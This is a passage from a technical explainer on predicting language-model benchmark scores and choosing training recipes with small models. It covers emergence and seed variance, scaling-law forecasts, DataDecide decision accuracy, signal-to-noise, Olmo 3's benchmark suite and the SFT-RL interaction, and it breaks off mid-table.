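Scoring rules do not explain every jump. An earlier paper led by Schaeffer attributed most emergent abilities to the metric, but *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained emergent. It offers a different explanation based on random variation between training runs.

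In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test examples had 40, so a model had to learn a method that worked beyond the lengths it had seen. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned such a method and one of models that had not. The proportion of successful runs grew gradually with size, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

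A developer who trains one model per size sees only one draw from each distribution. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 80% at the next. The smaller model will fail and the larger one succeed 56% of the time. Both will succeed 24% of the time, both will fail 14% of the time, and only the smaller one will succeed 6% of the time. The same recipe can therefore seem to show a jump, no change or a decline. For an ability like this, a developer needs to forecast the chance of success as well as the score of a successful run.

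To check whether the scoring rule had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer. This measure is continuous, but the clusters remained.

They found a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using existing language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training many such models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer with 80 different seeds and continued training. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training data, some of the smaller models scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The larger models all scored around or above that level. The smaller models' loss on the MMLU answers also formed clusters, but their loss on the training text did not, so a developer watching only the training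 loss could not have told that some runs had failed.

The experiment differs considerably from an ordinary pretraining run, because the models had to relearn something they had already learned. The models that scored near zero had also failed to follow the multiple-choice format, so their scores are a poor measure of how much of the subject matter they had retained.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found jumps in the probability of the right token itself, at the start of Schaeffer's chain. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds at each size. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers followed by the start of a repetition, which it had to continue. The probability of the right number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring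 checkpoints. The timing varied with the seed, and larger models learned the task earlier on average. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential attention heads (separate units that each apply their own pattern) recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the model had acquired a new mechanism and that the jump was not just a product of scoring.

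These findings are compatible with the strong correlations that Schaeffer and colleagues found for log probability. A rank correlation can be perfect even if a quantity barely changes for a long time and then jumps, as long as it never reverses. Baherwani and colleagues also studied narrow tasks, mostly with a single prompt for each. A broad benchmark mixes many skills that a model may learn at different times, so its average could rise smoothly even if each skill appears abruptly. If so, developers can forecast the average more reliably than they can forecast when a particular ability will appear, though a decision to pause may depend on that ability.

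### Predicting scores in two steps

The traditional way to forecast a benchmark score, according to *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), is to predict a loss from the size of the training run and then convert the loss to accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues tested this approach in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) on two open models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens.

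Their ladder had 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths for each size. Training them took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for the two target models together. For each benchmark, they measured the task loss, which is the negative log probability of the right answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. They fitted the loss formula from the previous section to these measurements.

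The second step uses an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the task loss, b is the accuracy of a very weak model, a is the distance from b to the top of the curve, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the four constants to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder. They smoothed the measurements, discarded the first tenth of each run, and added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to keep the curve sensible where the small models had no data.

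An error in loss affects predicted accuracy much more near the middle of this curve than near its ends. With a = 0.75, b = 0.25 and k = 10, an error of 0.02 changes predicted accuracy by about 3.8 points at the midpoint, but by only about 0.3 points when the loss is 0.4 above the midpoint. Small models at that end of the curve provide little evidence of how steeply accuracy will later rise.

Bhagia and colleagues measured the error of each step separately, then the error of the full forecast. The table gives errors as percentages of the actual values. The accuracy step uses the large model's actual task loss.

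| Benchmark | Loss step, 7B | Accuracy step, 7B | Full forecast, 7B | Full forecast, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| PIQA | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Social IQa | 4.3 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3 | 4.5 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0 | 7.6 | 16.9 | 17.5 |

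The average error was 3.8 percentage points of accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model. On four benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa), the forecasts were within 2 points for both models. On PIQA and Social IQa, the full forecast was more accurate than either step alone, so the errors from the two steps must have partly cancelled, whereas on ARC-Challenge they added up. A small final error can therefore result from larger errors in the individual steps, which may not cancel in the next forecast.

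The successful MMLU forecast also depends on how the test presents the questions. Bhagia and colleagues compared the model's loss on the full text of each answer. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter, but models with fewer than several billion parameters cannot do this reliably. A ladder of small models may therefore forecast scores in the full-text format but give very little information about scores on the same questions in the letter format.

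Developers can see some signs of forecast error before the large run. Benchmarks whose task loss fluctuated more over the last ten checkpoints of a small model also had larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Changing the intermediate loss can also reduce error, but the best choice varies. Using loss on C4 text reduced the ARC-Challenge error for the 7-billion-parameter model from 16.9% to 1.4%, but increased the MMLU error for the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer has to choose the loss before the large model's score is available.

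In a fixed setup, the link between loss and score can be quite regular. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* plotted accuracy against validation loss for its models, including runs on repeated and paraphrased text. On each task, all the runs fell on a single monotonic curve.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no single family of curves fits every task, and that averaging the loss discards useful information about individual tokens. It proposes a neural network that instead predicts the rest of a training run from the losses and accuracies so far. Across 66 tasks, this network outperformed S-shaped scaling laws by 44% on average. Because the method needs data from the first part of a run, it is better suited to deciding whether to continue that run than to choosing a training recipe beforehand.

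### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski and colleagues skip the intermediate loss. For models with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they propose

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Suppose the rescaled accuracy is 0.30 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 0.50 at 10²¹. The negative logarithm falls from 1.20 to 0.69, a factor of 0.58. Another tenfold increase in compute should reduce it to 0.40, which gives a rescaled accuracy of 0.67. On a test with four choices, this is an ordinary accuracy of about 75%.

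The team ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. To test the formula, they fitted it to runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. It was largest, at 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On LBPP, a programming test, the error was only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the actual score.

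Krajewski and colleagues also compared the direct law with the two-step method on their own models. The average relative error was 1.96% for the direct law and 6.35% for the two-step method with an S-shaped curve. The two-step method often fitted the smaller models better but predicted the larger ones worse, which they attribute to compounding errors. The size of the direct law's advantage is uncertain, because their separate results for the twelve benchmarks give it an average relative error of 4.72%.

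Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When they predicted accuracy from model size and data in a single step, the average error exceeded 30 points. They extrapolated much further, to target models with about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. Those targets were also trained on roughly 570 and 380 tokens per parameter, while the ladder stopped at 200. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio at 20 in their main test. They also fit a second formula with separate terms for model size and data, and its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs that included ratios of up to 160. The direct law thus has good support over short extrapolations, but these results do not show that it would have worked on Bhagia's targets.

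The direct law also needs a visible trend to extrapolate, so a developer cannot fit it if every pilot model it can afford to train scores no better than random guessing. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above random guessing because their results were too variable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) likewise describes a two-parameter law that fits accuracy directly when models score above chance on the task.

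### How often scores follow a regular trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether the score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the validation loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) did so closely. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, fluctuated widely, had no trend or rose suddenly.

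| | Lourie, Hu and Cho | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46 from an earlier study | 12 popular benchmarks |
| Basis of the prediction | Loss on a validation text | Training compute |
| Training data | Several text collections | One mixture, with a further check on C4 |
| Measure of success | Close fit to a straight line after transformation | Error on held-out larger runs |
| Main result | 39% of tasks fit closely | Average error of 2.0 points |

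The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Lourie, Hu and Cho count a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, while Krajewski's formula can describe an S-shape. Excluding runs near chance also removes much of the flat stretch that makes such a rise look sudden. The 39% is the share of close fits in one set of tasks, so it doesn't give a developer the probability that a forecast will succeed.

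Both papers also found that the training data matter. Krajewski and colleagues saw regular trends on code and mathematics tests when their training mixture included code and mathematical text. When they trained on C4 alone, their models did no better than chance on those tests, so the trends do not carry over to training data without such text. The law still fitted the C4 models well on the eight tasks where accuracy rose more than 10 points above chance.

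The choice of validation text can reverse a comparison of benchmark trends, just as it can reverse a comparison of losses. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, Lourie, Hu and Cho found that models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4 text, but later when it was measured on computer code. A direct law avoids this choice because it predicts scores from compute instead of loss.

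Other details of the setup can change the shape of a trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the earlier study with the DataDecide models on ten shared tasks and found marked differences on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the earlier study, which used fewer answer choices, but followed a clean trend in DataDecide. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared with a wider range. Some irregular results may therefore come from the experiment rather than the task, and Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better methods may eventually remove some of them.

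Researchers still disagree about what a developer should expect from a new benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues show that a simple law can work well on familiar benchmarks under a fixed recipe, once the models score clearly above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho show that even these conditions often fail to produce a clean trend elsewhere, so the developer has to check each task in the setup planned for the large run.

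### When larger models do worse

In inverse scaling, larger models get lower scores. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this can happen when a wrong answer is more probable as text than the right one, so larger, more confident models choose it more consistently.

One example is Hindsight Neglect, a test in which the model judges whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose a bet has a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50. Its expected value is +$85, so the right answer is yes even if the person happens to lose. The prompt begins with worked examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose. Looking only at the outcome gives the right answer in all of these examples, but that shortcut gives the wrong answer when a good bet loses.

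Scores on this task had fallen as models grew, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* found that GPT-4 reversed the trend. The title of *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) describes the same pattern. A developer who extrapolated from the earlier decline would have wrongly predicted a lower score for GPT-4.

Random variation between training runs can also make average accuracy fall temporarily as models grow. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size where the average fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs continued to improve. Training with several random seeds at each size would let a developer distinguish this pattern from a decline in every run.

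## Choosing between training recipes with small models

The score forecasts in the previous section were often wrong by 2 to 4 points, but a choice between two recipes depends only on which is better, so such errors may not affect it. The developer may not need a forecast at all, and can train a small model on each recipe and pick the one that scores higher.

To measure how often this works, Magnusson and colleagues use decision accuracy:

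decision accuracy = (1/|P|) × Σ I[sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)]

The sum runs over P, the set of all pairs of recipes A and B. ŷ is the score that the small-scale test predicts, y is the score at the target size, and I is 1 if the two signs agree and 0 otherwise. With 25 recipes there are 300 pairs, so a decision accuracy of 80% means the small-scale test ranks 240 pairs correctly. If there are no ties, decision accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, so 80% corresponds to a τ of 0.6.

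Decision accuracy counts every pair of recipes equally, even though misordering two nearly equal recipes loses little performance, so it does not measure how much performance the developer gives up. Suppose three recipes score 40, 42 and 41 at small scale and 60, 63 and 64 at full scale. The small-scale scores put two of the three pairs in the right order, but the developer still picks the second-best recipe and loses one point at full scale.

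### The DataDecide experiments

For the DataDecide suite, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, using 25 data recipes at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. The recipes include well-known web collections, more strictly filtered versions of them, mixtures of two collections, and versions of one collection without its code or its Reddit posts. Every full run used 100 training tokens per parameter. In each pair of recipes, the winner was the one with the higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters, averaged over the three seeds and, in the main comparison, over ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

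Ranking the recipes by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of the pairs in the right order. Each of these models takes about 2% of the compute of a target model, so testing all 25 recipes uses about half the compute of a single target run. The share of pairs ordered correctly rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used. Checkpoints from partway through larger runs ranked the recipes as well as finished smaller models trained with the same compute.

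The compute needed to predict which recipe would do better at the target scale varied greatly by benchmark. Rankings on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, were already informative with 100,000 times less compute than the target runs. HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, needed far more. On BoolQ, only checkpoints of the target runs themselves predicted the better recipe more accurately than guessing.

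Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of the scaling-law approach, most based on Bhagia's two-step method. For each recipe, they fitted a curve to results from models of several sizes, then chose the recipe with the highest predicted score. At best, this matched the decision accuracy of ranking recipes at a single model size with the same compute. The default version's accuracy predictions were off by 3.1 points on average. A version with separate terms for model size and data was off by 65.4 points, probably because every model had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, which makes the effects of size and data hard to separate.

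Extrapolation can in principle predict that one recipe will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot, but it also magnifies noise. With the four weights in the earlier example of a loss forecast (−1.10, −0.20, 0.70 and 1.60), independent errors of equal size at the four scales produce a forecast error about twice as large as any one of them. If few recipes change rank as models grow, the extra noise can outweigh the benefit of extrapolating.

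The 80% result covers only a 50-fold increase in compute. The jump to a frontier model is much larger, which leaves more room for the ranking of recipes to change.

### Metrics for models that cannot yet do the task

A small model may get almost every question wrong whichever recipe it is trained with, so the developer can't rank the recipes by accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues therefore tried using continuous proxy metrics instead of accuracy for the small models, while still predicting the accuracy of the large ones.

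| Metric | Quantity averaged over the questions |
|---|---|
| Correct probability | Probability of the right answer |
| Total probability | Sum of the probabilities of all listed answers |
| Normalized correct probability | Right answer's share of that sum |
| Margin | Probability of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer |
| Accuracy | 1 if the right answer is the most probable, otherwise 0 |

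At most small scales, correct probability and total probability did at least as well as any other metric, and on five of the ten benchmarks they did better. Total probability also rises when a model gives probability to wrong answers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it works anyway because it reflects whether the training data exposed the model to the subject at all. This fits Schaeffer's finding that comparing the right answer with the wrong ones weakens a metric's connection with compute.

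With these metrics, MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the programming benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model. With more than a tenth of the target compute, accuracy and the metrics that penalize wrong answers tended to overtake the simple probabilities, so the best metric depends on how far the developer has to extrapolate.

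Changing the metric for the small models did not help on two mathematics benchmarks, where decision accuracy stayed close to chance. It rose above 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues also replaced accuracy with correct probability at the target size. The small models could then be used to predict which recipe would lead the larger model to assign more probability to correct answers, but a developer who cares about solved problems would still have to show that higher probability leads to more solved problems.

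*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* gets more information out of each question by using a worked solution. The small model reads a solution written by a larger language model, and the test records whether each next token is among the small model's five most probable choices. The metric averages these results, giving more weight to common tokens. On DataDecide it reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about 0.001% of the target compute. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed about 10,000 times as much compute to match it.

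The method's reported result is for the best of 80 metrics on this task, so a developer who has to choose the metric beforehand should expect a somewhat worse result. In a separate experiment on ranking released models, the best single metric had an average rank correlation of 0.62 when the researchers chose it knowing the correct rankings, and 0.54 when they chose it based on other benchmarks. No single metric was best in every setting.

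### Signal and noise

Training 25 large models to find out which benchmarks give reliable rankings is not practical for most developers. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a cheaper check based on two quantities:

signal = max |m_j − m_k| / m̄

noise = √(Σ(m_i − m̄)² / (n − 1)) / m̄

For the signal, m_j and m_k are the final scores of any two models trained with similar compute, and m̄ is the average over all such models. For the noise, the m_i are the scores of the last n checkpoints of one run, and m̄ is their average. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. If the models score between 40 and 46 with an average of 43, and a run's late checkpoints average 43 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is 6/0.5 = 12. Dividing by the averages makes benchmarks with different units comparable.

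Heineman and colleagues evaluated 465 models on 30 benchmarks. The models included 225 from DataDecide, a 25-model scale ladder, the last 30 checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and 73 open models from other families. They also trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, varying the starting parameters in ten and the data order in the other ten.

When they used DataDecide models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict how the recipes would rank at 1 billion, neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy. The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79, which accounts for about 63% of the variation. They chose this definition of signal from more than 20 candidates because it gave the strongest correlation, so the figure may be slightly too high. But defining signal as the relative standard deviation of the models' scores worked almost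 as well, so the result does not depend on that choice.

Noise also matters when predicting a model's score. Across the 30 benchmarks, the noise in a 13-billion-parameter model's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the error of scaling-law forecasts for that model. If a model's score moves by a point from one checkpoint to the next, a forecast within 0.1 points of the final checkpoint's score is partly lucky.

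A benchmark can be useful at one scale and nearly useless at another. The table gives signal-to-noise ratios at the compute used for four OLMo 2 models.

| Benchmark | 1.5B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| Social IQa | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| MMLU Pro | 16.3 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Minerva MATH | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |

Social IQa lost most of its ability to distinguish between models as they improved, while Minerva MATH, a set of competition problems, became informative only once models could solve some of them. At these model sizes, the signal is measured by comparing models from different developers, which differ in much more than their data, so it may exaggerate how well a benchmark separates two versions of one developer's recipe.

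### Improving the ratio

Heineman and colleagues tested dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full test. On AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a language model, keeping six subtasks raised it by 5 points. More questions do not guarantee a better ranking, since a 1,000-question sample of ARC-Easy had higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU.

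They suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of badly written questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because with 57 subjects, chance alone would put about 7 in that group.

Replacing the usual score with bits-per-byte brought a larger improvement. Bits-per-byte is the kind of task loss that Bhagia and colleagues forecast, measured in bits. With this change, 150-million-parameter models predicted the better recipe at 1 billion parameters more accurately on 90% of the benchmarks, and the error of scaling-law forecasts fell on 73%. The signal-to-noise ratios in the table come from the 1-billion-parameter models.

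| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 | 29.0 | 59.7% | 61.7% |

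The 90% on Minerva MATH seems to contradict DataDecide, where mathematics stayed unpredictable, but the two results are for different prediction targets. Heineman's formula for decision accuracy applies the same metric to the small and large models, so the 90% measures how well bits-per-byte at one size predicts bits-per-byte at the other. Magnusson and colleagues also got good results on mathematics when they changed the metric at both sizes.

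Averaging the last few checkpoints of each run helped too. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the checkpoints of both the small and the large models, decision accuracy from 60 million to 1 billion parameters rose from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average bits-per-byte over all 30 benchmarks. Before the decision, a developer has only the small models' checkpoints to average, and averaging those alone gave 70.7%. With the usual scores, which are noisier, averaging the small models' checkpoints raised decision accuracy from 62.2% to 68.9%. On individual benchmarks scored in bits-per-byte, decision accuracy mostly changed by less than a point, and it fell on a few.

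Averaging recent scores can also help identify unpromising runs to stop early. At almost every stage of training, a moving average predicted the final ranking of runs better than scores from a single checkpoint did.

### A worked example of averaging

Suppose the true scores of two recipes at a given size differ by 1 point, and each final score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points around its true value. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2 = 1.13. If the errors are normally distributed, the better recipe scores higher with probability Φ(1/1.13) = Φ(0.88), or about 81%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

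Averaging the scores of five independent checkpoints of each model reduces the standard deviation of each model's score from 0.8 to 0.8/√5, or 0.36. The standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.51, and the chance of ranking the two models correctly rises to Φ(1.98), or about 98%. This takes only a few extra evaluations and no extra training.

But checkpoints from one run are not independent. They share the same starting parameters and data order, and each one continues from the last, so a run that scores too high by chance at one checkpoint will probably score too high at the next. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation ρ, the average of n checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

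| Correlation between checkpoints | One checkpoint | Five checkpoints | Unlimited checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 87% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 83% | 84% |

If the errors in checkpoint scores from the same run have a correlation of 0.5, no number of checkpoints raises the chance of picking the better recipe above 89%, because they all share that run's seed and data order. Training each recipe five times with different seeds and data orders would still reach 98%, but it would take five times the compute.

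Heineman and colleagues acknowledge that averaging checkpoints reduces only one of many sources of noise. In their 20 extra models, benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between seeds (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). A developer can therefore use one run to identify noisy benchmarks, but averaging that run's checkpoints does not necessarily remove the variation between seeds.

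Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations between seeds of up to 2 points at 1 billion parameters for some recipes on most benchmarks. If two recipes varied that much and truly differed by 1 point, even three full-size runs of each would rank them correctly only about 73% of the time. The full-size ranking of close pairs is uncertain, so even a perfect small-scale test would not always agree with it.

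### How the Olmo 3 team chose its benchmarks

The Allen Institute for AI applied these ideas to Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its researchers made many data decisions using models of at most 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes OlmoBaseEval, the collection of 43 tasks they built to guide these decisions.

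The researchers began by grouping benchmarks that rank models similarly, using 23,000 scores from 70 open models. A clustering program merged the most similar benchmarks step by step, and the researchers then moved a few by hand so that each group had a common format. The groups cover areas such as mathematics, code and science questions. A change to the data usually targets a whole area, so a group's average score is more relevant to the decision than any single test.

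Next they looked for the scale at which each benchmark becomes informative by plotting scores against training compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Bhagia's 25 ladder models covered the low end of this range, and the 70 open models covered the high end. A benchmark cannot guide small experiments if all the small models score at chance, or late decisions if the large models score near the maximum.

This led to two suites, Base Easy and Base Main. Base Easy is for small models and measures bits-per-byte on tasks that have a reference answer. Base Main uses the ordinary scores and is for decisions about the final pretraining run and midtraining, a later stage on a smaller set of specialized data. In the plots for each group of tasks, Base Easy separated models at the size of the small experiments, and the strongest models still had room to improve on Base Main.

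The team identified noisy tests by comparing how much scores varied across the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B with the spread of scores across 10 other models with similar compute. They removed BoolQ because models tended to switch between answering mostly yes and mostly no. They kept CruxEval, which asks for the input or output of a piece of code, but left it out of the average because its noise would have obscured differences on the other tests. They also replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where possible. For programming tests scored by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, they drew more samples per problem to get a steadier estimate.

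A team that bases hundreds of decisions on the same tests may end up with a recipe that suits those tests in particular. Ettinger and colleagues therefore held back four benchmarks until after the release. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model beat its OLMo 2 predecessor on all four, for example by 63.5 to 49.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. So the gains extended beyond the tests that guided development. But the team did not train the rejected recipes at full size, so the results cannot show how many of its individual choices were right.

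### Rankings that change with scale or settings

Even a precise small-scale test can pick the wrong recipe for the target size, because two recipes can change places as models grow, as in the crossing curves of the first section. Suppose 10% of pairs reverse between the small and the target size. A test that gets the small-scale order right 81% of the time will then choose the better recipe for the target about 75% of the time. Raising the test's small-scale accuracy to 98% brings this to 88%, and removing all noise brings it to 90%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because close pairs are probably both harder to measure and more likely to reverse.

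The signal-to-noise ratio cannot be used to predict such reversals because it describes a benchmark at only one scale. Measured in bits-per-byte, CommonsenseQA had a high ratio of 41.9 at 1 billion parameters, but the scores of the 150-million-parameter models put only 65.7% of recipe pairs in the right order. Either the ranking of the recipes really changed with scale or the smaller models' scores were much noisier. A developer would need repeated runs at more than one size to distinguish between these explanations.

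The ranking of two training recipes can also reverse at a single model size if the developer changes the training settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* compares DCLM, a large web collection, with a version that had more duplicates removed. In a 125-million-parameter model, DCLM gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores at one learning rate, but the other version did better on both at a slightly higher rate.

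The paper explains this with a single training step. For a learning rate η, the step reduces validation loss by approximately ηa − η²c/2, where a measures how well the training data's gradient matches the validation data's, and c depends on how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the update. Suppose one dataset has a = 1.0 and c = 8, and another has a = 0.8 and c = 4. The first reduces the loss more at η = 0.05 (0.040 against 0.035), but the second reduces it more at η = 0.15 (0.075 against 0.060).

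Developers usually tune the settings of a large run to the chosen data, but small experiments often use the same settings for every recipe. DataDecide adjusts the learning rate to model size but not to the recipe, so its 80% figure does not directly measure how well small models predict the best recipe after tuning.

Tuning every small model would take a lot of compute, so the paper proposes training them all with a learning rate at least 30 times smaller than usual, where the first term dominates. The small models learn less, but their ranking of the datasets becomes more stable. With this change, the ranking of 23 recipes by validation loss from 125-million-parameter models had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned 1-billion-parameter models of a different family. The proof covers only a simplified type of network, and the test stops at 1 billion parameters.

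## Predicting performance after post-training

Experiments with small models can show the correct ranking of training recipes, but that ranking applies only to base models. Users get models that have also gone through fine-tuning and RL, which help some base models more than others. In the weight-decay experiment described earlier, the setting with the lowest pretraining loss produced the worst of the three models after fine-tuning.

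### How fine-tuning and RL change a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. For reasoning models, the answers are often worked solutions written by a stronger model. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower its loss on the tokens of each answer. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but there is much less text, and the algorithm often goes through it several times (each pass is an epoch). The model learns the format of a good answer along with ways of reasoning.

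In RL with verifiable rewards, the model learns from its own answers. Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one problem, say eight, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. After some rescaling, the algorithm makes the answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

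If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that its eight answers include both right and wrong ones is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 83% when p is 0.2, but only 0.8% when p is 0.001. How much RL can add therefore depends on how often the model solves each problem, which cannot be determined from its average score.

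### pass@k as a measure of what RL can use

Suppose one model always solves the same 20% of problems and never the rest, while another has a 20% chance of solving each problem.

| | Always solves 20% of problems | Solves every problem 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| pass@8 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| pass@32 | 0.20 | over 0.99 |
| Mixed groups of eight answers | 0% | 83% |

The two models score the same on a single attempt, but more attempts help only the second. RL also has far more to reinforce in the second model, because most of its groups contain both right and wrong answers. The first model never produces a mixed group, so GRPO cannot improve it on these problems. It could still improve if the training set also had problems it sometimes solves.

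To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n answers to each problem, count the c right ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the sample are all wrong. With 4 right answers out of 256, pass@1 is 0.016 and pass@64 is 0.69.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random is almost certain to be right at least once in 64 attempts. The measure works better on problems with many possible answers, or when someone also checks the reasoning.

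### When a better fine-tuned model gains less from RL

In many companies, different teams run SFT and RL, and the SFT team hands over the model with the highest score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether that model also gives the best result after RL in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours, and averaged the scores over seven mathematics benchmarks.

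The model with the highest score after SFT was often not the best after RL. Eight epochs of SFT gave a higher score than two epochs on the same examples, but a visibly lower score after RL, despite using four times the SFT compute. Training on only the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on a random sample, probably because short solutions resemble what the model already writes, but the resulting model was significantly worse after RL. As SFT continued on Qwen3-4B, the score before RL rose substantially, while the score after RL stayed about the same or fell.

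The team then looked for better predictors. One was pass@64, estimated from 256 answers per problem. Another was the loss on held-out SFT examples, which eventually rises when a model is trained on the same data too many times, even while its benchmark score is still improving. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the score after RL.

| What differed between the candidates | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
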